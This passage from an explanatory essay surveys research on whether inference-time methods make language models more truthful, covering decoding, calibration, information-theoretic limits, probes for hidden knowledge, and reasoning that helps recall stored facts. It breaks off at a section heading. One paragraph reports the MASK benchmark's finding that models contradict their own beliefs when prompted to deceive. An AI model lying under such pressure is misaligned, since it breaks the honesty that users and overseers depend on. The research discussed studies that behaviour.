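# Can inference-time methods make a language model more truthful than its training made it?

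## The question and the background it needs

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its predictions depend on its weights, billions of numbers that stay fixed after training. An inference-time method changes how people run the trained model without changing its weights. A user can reword the prompt, ask for reasoning before the answer, draw twenty answers and count how often each appears, choose words by a different rule, or alter the numbers passing through the network as it runs. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats extra computation at this stage as a kind of search, and notes that in many cases a small model with time to reason beats a much larger one that has to answer at once. It is less obvious whether extra computation can also make a model's statements about the world true more often, since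 search would not seem to help if the model never learned the relevant fact.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) includes the question of which well-known band gave its first concert at the Boardwalk club. The answer is Oasis. Suppose a model names another band. The fact may be missing from its weights, because it was rare in the training text or the model was too small to hold it. Or the weights may hold the fact, but the question fails to bring it out. This happens in the "reversal curse", where a model that correctly answers where Oasis first played can fail when asked which band first played at that club. Or the fact may be missing, but the model may have enough related knowledge, such as the club's city and years and which local bands were starting out then, that it could have narrowed down the candidates with a few steps of inference it didn't take.

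Training can also favour the wrong answer. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, asked four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest replied only that you smash a mirror, which is true but unhelpful. The largest replied that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call such an answer an imitative falsehood, a false answer that has high probability in the training text. They contrast it with a plain failure to learn, such as GPT-3's answer of 14812 to 1241 × 123, a mistake it did not pick up from people on the web.

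An ordinary accuracy score counts all these errors alike, though they need different remedies. Kim (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, separates them by testing whether any equivalent wording of the question gets the right answer from the same weights. If one does, the model has the knowledge but applies it inconsistently, and changing the prompt or decoding may be enough. Otherwise, the remedy is probably retraining or an outside source. *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs* (2024) describes a middle case, in which the right answer is one of several candidates with no clear favourite, and rates a fix without outside knowledge as possible but unlikely in that case. Both extremes are common, and *HACK* (2025) documents errors with and without the relevant knowledge in several models and datasets.

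### How one set of weights gives many answers

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Separate code, called the decoder, picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of each token's probability given the question and the answer's earlier tokens, as Huang, Block and colleagues set out in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024).

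Greedy decoding, the usual baseline in experiments, always takes the most probable next token, but often doesn't return the model's most probable complete answer. With invented numbers, suppose that after the Boardwalk question the token "The" has probability 0.55 and "Oasis" 0.45. Greedy decoding takes "The". That 0.55 is then split among all the bands whose names begin with "The", and if the likeliest of them gets half, its probability as a complete answer is 0.275, lower than the 0.45 for "Oasis". Computing the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most probable one is intractable in the worst case (NP-hard), as Huang and colleagues point out. A model's default output can therefore differ from its most probable answer, whether or not that answer is true.

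The alternative is to draw the next token at random according to the probabilities. Before the draw, the decoder raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is a setting called temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 1 the draw follows the model's own probabilities. At T = 0.5 the 0.55 and 0.45 above become about 0.60 and 0.40, and as T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding. Higher temperatures give more variety, though perhaps less than one would guess. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) drew 25 answers per question from each of five open models at T = 0.7 and again at T = 1.0. The most frequent answer changed in only 2.9 percent of question-model pairs.

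The random draws come from a number generator that starts from a seed. If the weights, prompt, settings and seed stay the same, so does the output, apart from variation caused by hardware. Changing any of them may produce a different answer. Some recent models also let the user switch written reasoning on or off, so researchers can vary the amount of computation while keeping the weights and question the same.

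A common measure of what a model can produce is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample has a 10 percent chance of being correct, pass@1 is 10 percent and pass@20 is about 88 percent. Someone still has to identify a correct answer among the twenty.

### Truthfulness, honesty and calibration

*Truthful AI* (2021), a proposal for standards of AI speech, defines a system as truthful if whatever it states is true, honest if it believes whatever it states, and undeluded if whatever it believes is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded must therefore be truthful, but an honest system with false beliefs can still state falsehoods.

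In practice, truthfulness is the degree to which a model's statements are true. A model can become more truthful by making more true statements or by making fewer false ones, and these are very different achievements. Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would get a perfect truthfulness score.

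*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards deception. The model lies if it contradicts that answer under pressure, for instance when asked to write a press statement when the truth would be embarrassing. An inference-time method that stopped a model from lying would therefore make it more truthful only where its beliefs were already correct. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60).

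A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70 percent of the answers in which it has 70 percent confidence are correct. A model that is nearly always wrong can still be perfectly calibrated if its confidence is as low as its accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) criticises most tests of factual error for checking only whether the answer was correct, which treats a model that was confidently wrong the same as one that was wrong but expressed doubt. Calibration matters for inference-time methods because many of them use the model's confidence to choose among answers. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, summarising earlier work, note that models can be calibrated after their initial training on text, but that the later training that turns them into assistants often worsens their calibration.

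### The argument that nothing new can come out

There is a short argument that inference-time methods must fail. A model's output is a function of its weights, the question and a random seed. The seed is unrelated to the facts, so any information the output contains about the right answer was already in the weights or the question.

Information theory makes this exact. Take the question as given, and call the correct answer A, the weights W and the final output R. The mutual information I(A; W) measures, in bits, how much knowing W reduces one's uncertainty about A. The data-processing inequality states that if R depends on A only by way of W, then I(A; R) ≤ I(A; W). The proof, which *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) builds from the chain rule for mutual information, takes one line. What W and R jointly reveal about A splits up in two ways:

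I(A; W) + I(A; R | W) = I(A; R) + I(A; W | R)

Given W, the output contains no further information about A, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, and the inequality follows. A lucky seed may produce the right answer, but *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) gives a version of the inequality for individual objects in which randomness adds information only with negligible probability.

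In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) apply the inequality to any procedure that queries a fixed model any number of times, can base each query on earlier replies, and computes a final answer from the transcript. This includes long reasoning, voting and self-checking. Their definition excludes steering a model's internal states, but the inequality still holds as long as the steering uses only the weights.

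They also derive a lower bound on the error rate for what they call arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, that can't be inferred from patterns in other facts. With m equally likely candidates, the error rate is at least 1 − (I(A; W) + 1) / log₂ m, where I(A; W) is the number of bits of information the weights hold about the answer. For a birthday, m is 365, so a model whose weights hold no information about the date must be wrong at least 88 percent of the time, whatever it does at inference. (The bound is loose, since pure guessing is wrong 99.7 percent of the time.) If the weights hold four bits about the date, the bound drops to 41 percent.

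### Why the argument does not settle the matter

The inequality limits a model's answers by what its weights contain. The model's default answer need not use everything in the weights, and we should not expect it to.

In the earlier example of 1241 × 123, the two factors fully determine the product, so working it out adds no information in the sense the inequality uses. GPT-3 still got it wrong. Writing down 124,100, 24,820 and 3,723 and adding them gives the correct answer, 152,643. Intermediate steps can therefore make it possible to state an answer without adding information about it.

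Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) define this formally in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They fix a family V of predictors that an observer can actually run, and measure how much a piece of data X improves the best prediction of Y within that family. If V contains every possible predictor, this measure equals ordinary mutual information, but with a limited V the two can differ. For example, an encrypted message and its plain text carry the same mutual information about the sender's plans, because unlimited computation could recover the plain text. For a reader who cannot break the cipher, the encrypted message has almost no usable information, and decrypting it increases that amount substantially.

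Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality, which is a little strong, since the inequality still holds for the quantity it covers. *Data Checklist* (2024) says more carefully that processing creates no new information but can make existing information more usable. For the larger cases, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point to mathematicians who reason from axioms and to AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman chess from the rules and self-play alone. They conclude that the classical measures, which show almost no gain in either case, assume an observer with unlimited computing power. AlphaZero changed its weights as it learned, so it shows what computation can extract in general but is not an example of an inference-time method.

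The inequality is also not about truth. Mutual information measures dependence, so a source that always gives the wrong one of two options carries as much information as a source that is always right. On a small set of yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues report accuracy of 5.7 percent, far below the 50 percent expected from a coin flip. Reversing the answers would have made most of them right. But knowing to reverse them requires some knowledge of the source's reliability, and whether a source can provide that knowledge about itself is an old problem in epistemology. Imitative falsehoods raise the same difficulty, since the weights may well contain both the superstition about mirrors and its correction.

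So whether inference-time methods help is an empirical question for each kind of error. Zhao and colleagues distinguish compute-limited cases, where the model has enough information but fails to extract it, from information-limited cases, where it doesn't have enough. They ran GPT-5 mini on questions that require hard-to-find facts. With a search tool, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2 to 53.0 percent. Without one, using nearly twenty times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than ten percentage points.

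Search, human labels and feedback from running code all bring in information from outside the model. A calculator brings no facts about the world but takes over the computation. Results obtained with such aids don't show whether a model can do better on its own resources. Labels are the easiest of these aids to overlook. A researcher who uses a few hundred statements marked true or false to choose a steering direction has given the system information that its weights did not supply.

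### Surfacing, deriving and reweighting

When a method does raise a model's score with no outside help, three things may have happened.

An inference-time method may have surfaced a fact, meaning it got the model to state something it had stored but did not say by default. To show this, a researcher needs evidence, independent of the method, that the model had stored the fact. Calderon and colleagues get this evidence by turning reasoning off and giving the model the Wikipedia passage that contains the fact, cut off just before the answer. They count the fact as stored if the model supplies the missing name in more than half of its gradable tries, either from the passage alone or when the passage ends in a direct question. A method that surfaces knowledge should help much more with stored facts than with other facts.

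Deriving means using extra computation to reach a conclusion that the model has not stored but that follows from what it has stored, like the product above. A model has likely derived an answer if it gets the answer right even though the answer fails the storage test and its premises pass. The answer should also depend on the intermediate steps, so corrupting one should make the answer wrong. Calderon and colleagues warn that a right answer without evidence of storage could also be an educated guess, or a stored fact that their test missed.

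Reweighting shifts probability among the answers the model would have given anyway, using a rule that does not itself depend on which answers are true. Majority voting is the clearest example. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60 percent of the time, the majority of 25 independent draws is right about 85 percent of the time, but if it answers correctly 40 percent of the time, the majority is right only about 15 percent of the time. Reweighting therefore typically improves accuracy on questions where the correct answer was already the most likely and reduces it on the others, so the average result depends on the mix of questions in the test.

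Surfacing and reweighting both move probability from one answer to another. They differ in whether the rule favours true answers because they are true or only because they were popular. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial check by comparing pass@k with reasoning on and off, up to a hundred samples. If reasoning only made already likely answers likelier, the two curves should converge as k grows, since repeated sampling would find those answers anyway. A gap that persists or widens suggests that reasoning reaches answers the model almost never produces without it.

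### The tests

TruthfulQA, one of a few question sets that recur in the experiments, has 817 questions on common misconceptions in 38 categories such as health, law and finance. The questions were written to trip models up, and just over half come from a pool that excluded any question GPT-3 consistently got right. In 2021 the best model was truthful on 58 percent of the questions, against 94 percent for a human participant. Larger models generally did worse, but Ren and colleagues note that still larger ones have since reversed that trend.

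Three question sets test recall of facts. SimpleQA Verified is a cleaned-up selection of 1,000 short, hard questions, about 90 percent of which need only a single fact. EntityQuestions fills fixed templates with names, so odd phrasing cannot make a question hard. TriviaQA contains questions written by quiz enthusiasts.

GPQA consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are meant to be hard to answer with a web search. MATH consists of competition math problems. A method can raise a model's score on MATH by improving its derivations without helping it recall any new facts, so a gain there is weak evidence that the method would help with the Boardwalk club.

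## How much a model stores but does not say

An inference-time method can bring out a fact only if the weights hold it, so the room for improvement depends on how many facts a model stores without stating them. Calderon and colleagues describe this gap with two terms from the study of human memory. A model encodes a fact if the fact is somewhere in its weights, and recalls it if it gives the fact in reply to an ordinary question. Recall is easy to observe, but researchers have to infer encoding from the numbers inside the network or from what the model writes when it gets more help than the question alone.

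### Ranking answers from outputs and from internal states

The usual test of knowledge asks a question once and grades the reply, but the reply depends on the wording and the decoder as well as on what the model has stored. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, instead measure how well a model separates right answers from wrong ones. They list plausible answers to a question, pair every correct answer with every incorrect one, and use the model to give each answer a score. The model's knowledge of the fact, K, is the share of pairs that the score puts in the right order:

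K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct-incorrect pairs)

A K of 1 means every correct answer outranks every incorrect one. The full definition averages K over all rewordings of the question, but the experiments used only one wording per question to save computation.

The same model can have a different K for each way of scoring. External scores use only the model's output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tried three: the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True). For P(True), they show the model the question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and take the probability that the model says yes. The internal score comes from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's hidden state (the numbers one layer of the network computes) after the model has processed the question and a proposed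 answer. If the internal score gives a clearly higher K than any external score, Gekhman and colleagues say the model has hidden knowledge.

One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, gave these scores to six candidates:

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
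|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. Generation probability ranks "Volvo" above three wrong answers but below "BMW", and ranks "Volvo Buses" above none, so K is 3/8. P(True) does better, but it ties "Volvo Buses" with "BMW Group" and ranks "Volvo" below two wrong answers. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly. K measures only the order of the answers, though, and the probe gives all six a probability below 0.5, including 0.465 for "Volvo Buses".

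The full study tested three small open models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, on about 1,700 questions from EntityQuestions. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author, because such facts are hard to guess and have a single answer. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues took the greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1. Another language model graded the answers, and its accuracy was above 99 percent when checked against human grading. On 64 percent of questions, the dataset's answer was not among the samples, so the researchers added it by hand.

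The probe gave a higher K than the best external score for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40 percent, equivalent to an internal K of 0.7 against an external K of 0.5. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma but only 14 percent for Llama. P(True) was always the best external score, and it did especially well on Llama. Llama can therefore endorse many of the answers it fails to produce when it is shown them.

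### Answers that never come up

On 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On 9 percent of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate, although the model never generated it. That figure falls to 7.2 percent if the model must also have given the correct answer a probability below 1 percent. Drawing more samples or choosing among them better helps little with such facts.

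Gekhman and colleagues then used the probe to choose an answer from the 1,000 samples:

| How the answer is chosen | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21.2 |
| Most frequent sample | 22.0 |
| Sample with the highest generation probability | 22.3 |
| Sample with the highest probe score | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, after adding the true answer by hand | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.3 |

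The probe improves on greedy decoding by 2.5 percentage points, or 12 percent in relative terms. If the correct answer were always among the candidates, the relative gain would be about 52 percent. A method that only chooses among samples cannot achieve the additional 40 percent. The last row shows a separate loss, because the samples contained a correct answer on 44.3 percent of questions and the probe picked it in little more than half of those cases. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that many of the correct answers it missed were guesses, which the model had no reason to prefer.

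### How much the probe owes to its labels

The probe was trained on 2,000 other questions, each with one answer marked right and one marked wrong. Those labels add information from outside the model, which could account for some of the probe's accuracy.

The probe can't have learned the test answers directly, because Gekhman and colleagues removed every test question from the training set. For questions about marriages, they also made sure that no person asked about in one set was the answer to a question in the other. Halving the training set barely changed the probe's performance, which also suggests that it was not learning facts from the labels.

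The labels could still have taught the probe what right answers tend to look like, or which questions are easy. Gekhman and colleagues made two design choices to address this. They took the wrong answers used in training from the model itself, because invented ones would often be improbable and the probe could succeed by detecting that. They also used only questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding, then sampled more answers to each question until one was wrong. Without this pairing, right answers would come mostly from easy questions and wrong ones from hard questions, and the probe might learn to recognise easy questions. The researchers argue for both choices but did not test whether the alternatives would have done worse.

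A probe could learn to prefer tidy names in the dataset's style. The right answers in its training data were greedy answers that matched the dataset's wording exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled at temperature 2, where text becomes erratic. The true answers that the researchers added by hand are also tidy names in the dataset's style. This problem would most affect the 9 percent figure and the 40 percent gain that sampling can't reach. It is less of a concern for the 2.5-point gain from choosing among samples, because the model wrote all of those candidates.

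In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found that surface cues predicted whether small models' conclusions to logic problems were correct at least as well as probes on the hidden states did. The cues were ten visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete. However, those models often failed by writing fragments, and a short list of company names offers fewer such clues.

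Villuri and colleagues also found that much apparently hidden knowledge was already in the output probabilities. They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered yes every time. When one valid and one invalid conclusion were compared, however, the model gave yes a higher probability for the valid one 89 percent of the time. A probe of the model's internal states ranked the valid one higher 96 percent of the time. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the gap between the two methods was less than one percentage point. Requiring a higher probability before counting an answer as yes raised the small model's accuracy from 50 to 81 percent, without access to its internal states.

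A badly placed cut-off can't by itself explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because K measures only the order of the answers, which moving the cut-off doesn't change. A fairer comparison might still narrow the gap. By definition, hidden knowledge requires the internal score to beat every possible external score, but Gekhman and colleagues tested only three, and none of these was trained on labels, as the internal score was. The same imbalance affects *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2025), in which trained probes picked the right option more often than Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B did themselves.

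Another control is to train the probe on a different model's hidden states. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues, 2026) did this for a related task, predicting from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. Probes on another model's states did about as well as probes on the model's own, largely because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. On factual questions where two models differed, a model's own states gave an advantage of about 5 percent, and in mathematics they gave none. So probes detect some signal specific to each model's memory, but much of what they detect in this task is question difficulty. *Inside-Out* is less affected by this problem because it compares answers to the same question.

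It is also unclear whether probes detect truth or only something correlated with it. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, which led up to *Inside-Out*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) found that probes generalize only between tasks that require similar skills.

### Testing storage with prompts alone

Sampling a model a thousand times with one prompt reveals only the answers that prompt makes likely. Calderon and colleagues suggest that a different prompt may elicit some of the knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's internal states. Their method needs no access to those states, so it also works on commercial models.

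They built WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. According to one passage, three former members of the group Friends Again formed the band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. A model encodes this fact if it passes either version of the storage test described earlier, in which the passage stops just before Paterson's name. The fact counts as known only if the model passes four questions without the passage. Two differently worded questions ask for the bassist, and two reversed questions give the bassist and ask for the band. The model answers each question eight times, with the same pass mark of more than half.

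Thirteen models took the tests with written reasoning on and off, producing more than four million answers, though only answers without reasoning count towards encoding. The results put each fact into one of five profiles, shown here as percentages of facts for four of the models:

| Profile | Test results | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | encoded, known without reasoning | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
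| Recall with thinking | encoded, known only with reasoning | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | encoded, not known even with reasoning | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Encoding failure | neither encoded nor known | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Inference without encoding | not encoded, known only with reasoning | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were both frontier models when the study came out in early 2026. GPT-5 encodes 95 percent of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro 98 percent, but without reasoning, GPT-5 fails to recall about a third of all the facts and Gemini 3 Pro about a quarter. In the models specially trained to reason, reasoning recovers 40 to 65 percent of the facts that are encoded but not directly known, and at most about 20 percent of those that are not encoded. This difference suggests that reasoning mostly helps a model reach facts it has stored, though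 it does not show how.

Larger models store more facts, but they don't recall all of the additional ones. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, encoding failures fall from 85 to 23 percent of facts, while recall failures rise from 13 to 32 percent. Training can also damage recall. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that after a model had extra training in a specialised field, its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 65 to 44 percent, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady. Those tests cover different facts, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the lost trivia answers were still in the weights.

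### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro had encoded nearly as large a share of obscure facts as of popular ones, but recalled fewer of the obscure facts it had encoded. Researchers have usually assumed that language models do worse on obscure facts because they never stored them. The study compared facts from the least visited fifth of its Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. The model had encoded 94.5 percent of the rare facts and 99.5 percent of the popular ones. Without reasoning, it recalled 63 percent of the rare facts it had encoded and 85 percent of the popular ones. Reasoning added 20 points for the rare facts and 11 for the popular ones, which closed a little under half of the gap in recall.

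Reversed questions show a similar pattern. GPT-5 could answer direct questions about 83 percent of the facts it had encoded and reversed questions about 74 percent. If the models had stored each link in one direction only, reversed questions should also be harder in multiple-choice form. They were no harder for any of the 13 models, and they were easier for nine. So the models can often recognise an answer that they can't produce. Recognition is an easier task, however, since a model can sometimes find the right option by ruling out the other three. With reasoning on, GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions shrank from nine points to two.

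Changing a question's wording made much less difference than changing its direction. None of 104 comparisons between a question phrased much like Wikipedia and a more natural version showed a significant difference in the share of facts the model got right. These comparisons are of totals, so the model may still get a particular fact right with one wording and wrong with the other. But there is little reason here to expect that rewording questions, perhaps the easiest inference-time method, will raise overall accuracy much.

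### How generous the storage test is

A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tests, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it answers all four questions correctly. This difference in criteria alone widens the gap between what a model encodes and what it knows. In a made-up example, a model with an independent 90 percent chance of success on each test and question would pass at least one of the two tests 99 percent of the time, but answer all four questions correctly only 66 percent of the time. Real results are unlikely to be independent because they concern the same fact, so the example probably exaggerates the effect.

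Calderon and colleagues defend the asymmetry by arguing that one success shows a fact is stored, whereas real knowledge should not depend on how someone asks. That is reasonable, but it makes their headline figures overstate how often a person with a single question will run into the problem. GPT-5 failed at least one of the four questions for 35 percent of the facts it had encoded, but the figure falls to 17 percent when only the two direct questions are counted.

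A capable model might also use the passages in the encoding test, which have a median length of 100 words, to guess a fact it has never stored. The answer never appears in the passage, and the researchers screened out gaps that were easy to fill, such as the country where a Johannesburg-based airline has its headquarters. They also report that the strongest models still encode nearly all the facts if passing requires 99 percent of the answers to be correct instead of half, although a model could also make the same confident guess each time.

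The small Gemma model had the same passages and encoded only 14 percent of the facts, which is further evidence that the passages do not simply give the answers away. But larger models are better at guessing as well as remembering, and none of these safeguards measures how often GPT-5 could fill the gap by guessing. Testing it on passages about events after its training ended would measure this, because it could not have stored the answers.

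Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia because models were likely to have encoded its facts, which let them measure encoding even in small models. They caution that the results may not carry over to other sources. Even the benchmark's rarest facts appear in Wikipedia, which developers tend to include in training data, so the 95 to 98 percent figure is weak evidence of how much models encode from a local court record or a minor product manual. Zhao and colleagues' experiment with hard-to-find facts may be closer to those cases. In that experiment, GPT-5 mini gained nothing from extra reasoning without a search tool, as one would expect if most of the answers were missing from its weights.

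## Writing out reasoning before answering

Reasoning before answering helps with arithmetic because a product like 1241 × 123 breaks into easier partial products. The question about which band first played at the Boardwalk can't be broken down this way, since no chain of logical steps leads from the club to Oasis. Reasoning still helps with such questions. In models trained to reason, it recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that Calderon and colleagues found to be stored but not directly known.

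Writing out reasoning may help by giving the model more computation. A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each token, so writing more tokens before the answer gives it more passes, whatever the tokens are. The content of the text could also matter, since the model predicts each token from the text before it. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, suggest that a model may recall Canberra as Australia's capital more easily after writing about the country's major cities and about purpose-built capitals. They take the idea from spreading activation, a 1975 theory of human memory in which thinking of one concept makes related ones easier to retrieve. Reasoning may instead just favour answers that the model would often have given anyway.

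### The same weights with reasoning on and off

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues tested these explanations on hybrid models, which can run with or without written reasoning. In Qwen3, for example, an empty reasoning block in the prompt turns reasoning off, so the model goes straight to its answer (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*).

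The experiment tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B on 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions. The EntityQuestions items covered the same four kinds of fact as in *Inside-Out*. Each model answered every question up to 100 times in each mode, without web search.

Pass@k was higher with reasoning for every model on both question sets. The gap did not close as k grew, and it often widened. It should have closed if reasoning only made likely answers more likely. On SimpleQA Verified, reasoning nearly doubled Qwen3's pass@k in some cases. Earlier studies of math and coding usually compared a base model with a version trained to reason, and they tended to find gains at small k but not at large k.

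These results favour surfacing over reweighting, but Qwen3's sampling settings differed between the two modes. The researchers used top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p and discards the rest. They set p to 0.95 in both modes for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but for Qwen3 they followed the developer's recommendation of 0.95 with reasoning and 0.8 without. If the first token of a correct name was discarded, Qwen3 could not produce that name without reasoning, however many samples were drawn. Qwen3's gap may therefore overstate the effect of reasoning.

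Gekhman and colleagues summarise each pair of curves with a weighted average of the relative gains, which gives more weight to large k:

Ω = [Σ k × (onₖ − offₖ) / offₖ] / Σ k

Here onₖ and offₖ are pass@k with and without reasoning, and both sums run from k = 1 to 100. Ω was highest for Qwen3, the least accurate of the three models. The researchers infer that weaker models have more knowledge they can't readily access. But Ω measures relative gain, so a five-point rise counts as 50 percent for a model that starts at 10 percent and as 10 percent for one that starts at 50 percent.

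Some of the questions might need several steps after all. SimpleQA Verified labels those that are multi-step or require reasoning, and Ω was no higher for them than for the others, but there were so few that the test could have missed a moderate difference. Zhao and colleagues found a large difference between SimpleQA, the larger set from which SimpleQA Verified comes, and FRAMES, whose questions combine several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. Reasoning raised GPT-5's accuracy from 20.1 to 41.4 percent on SimpleQA and from 14.6 to 64.9 percent on FRAMES. Breaking a question into steps evidently helps when the question combines several facts, but it can't explain the gains on EntityQuestions, whose templates ask for a single fact.

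### Extra computation from meaningless text

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether computation alone helps. They replaced the reasoning text, or trace, that Gemini 2.5 Flash had written for each question with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again. The accuracy of a single answer rose from 20.6 percent without reasoning to 26.2 percent with the filler on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on EntityQuestions. They call this the computational buffer effect.

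Reasoning mode might help by itself, for instance if the model had seen more training examples in that mode. To check, the researchers also ran the model in reasoning mode with the phrase written only once. The model did consistently worse this way than with the full-length filler, so the amount of computation matters too.

On SimpleQA Verified, performance improved with more filler up to about 2,048 tokens, then declined at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. No length of filler matched real reasoning on Ω, but filler came close for a single answer. With its own reasoning traces, the model scored 27.9 percent on SimpleQA Verified and 56.9 percent on EntityQuestions, after the researchers had dropped a few questions from each set. Most of the improvement in a single answer therefore seems not to depend on relevant content. The content may matter more for reaching answers that come up only once in many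 samples.

In one example, when asked what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model answered 2019 without reasoning. With reasoning, it restated the question, planned a web search that it could not run, and gave the correct year, 2018. It also answered 2018 with the full-length filler, but gave a wrong answer with the single phrase. A one-year difference could easily be luck, so the pass@k curves are much better evidence than this example.

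Other models can use filler too. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave DeepSeek V3 problems such as adding 93 to Mozart's age at death. Putting dots or a counting sequence between the question and the answer raised accuracy from 54 to about 72 percent. Filler before the question did not help, presumably because the model had not yet read the question.

These questions mix recall with arithmetic, though, and the filler may have helped mainly with the arithmetic. In a version that required adding two recalled facts, Brauer and colleagues could often read both facts, but not their sum, from the model's internal states when its answer was wrong.

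### Related facts as cues

The traces in *Thinking to Recall* tend to list candidate answers, describe a search or mention related facts, and they rarely contain a derivation. Gekhman and colleagues use the term factual priming for the idea that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve.

They tested it by having Gemini 2.5 Pro extract the facts from each trace. They then removed facts that only repeated the question, and statements that linked the question to the correct answer or to the answer the model had given. Next, they turned reasoning off, supplied the remaining facts as context and asked the question again. To control for the longer prompt, they replaced the facts with a statement that the context contained no factual information, repeated to a similar length.

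The real facts raised pass@k well above the control and recovered most of the gain from reasoning. Replacing the reasoning trace with the facts, while keeping reasoning on, improved the results further. On EntityQuestions, this matched full reasoning with far less computation.

When asked who the tenth king of Nepal was, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly answered Jitari Malla with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it listed ten kings and correctly answered Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. Researchers then turned reasoning off and gave the model the facts from its reasoning, including the first nine kings, but left out the statement that Birendra was the tenth. The model again named Birendra. When they gave it meaningless text of similar length instead, it named Prithvi Bir Bikram Shah, the seventh king.

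This example may be closer to deriving an answer than to surfacing a stored one. A model could store the order of succession without storing that Birendra was the tenth king, and listing the first nine kings reduces the question to who came next. Questions about someone's spouse or record label have no such sequence, but related facts helped on EntityQuestions too.

The facts could also give the answer away, because the filter kept those that mentioned it in another context. When the researchers removed every fact that mentioned the answer, the benefit shrank but remained considerable. It is harder to rule out that the model was already close to an answer when it wrote the trace, which may have influenced the facts it mentioned. The experiment shows that the facts can help the model produce the answer, but it is weaker evidence that they did so in the original trace.

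### When the recalled facts are false

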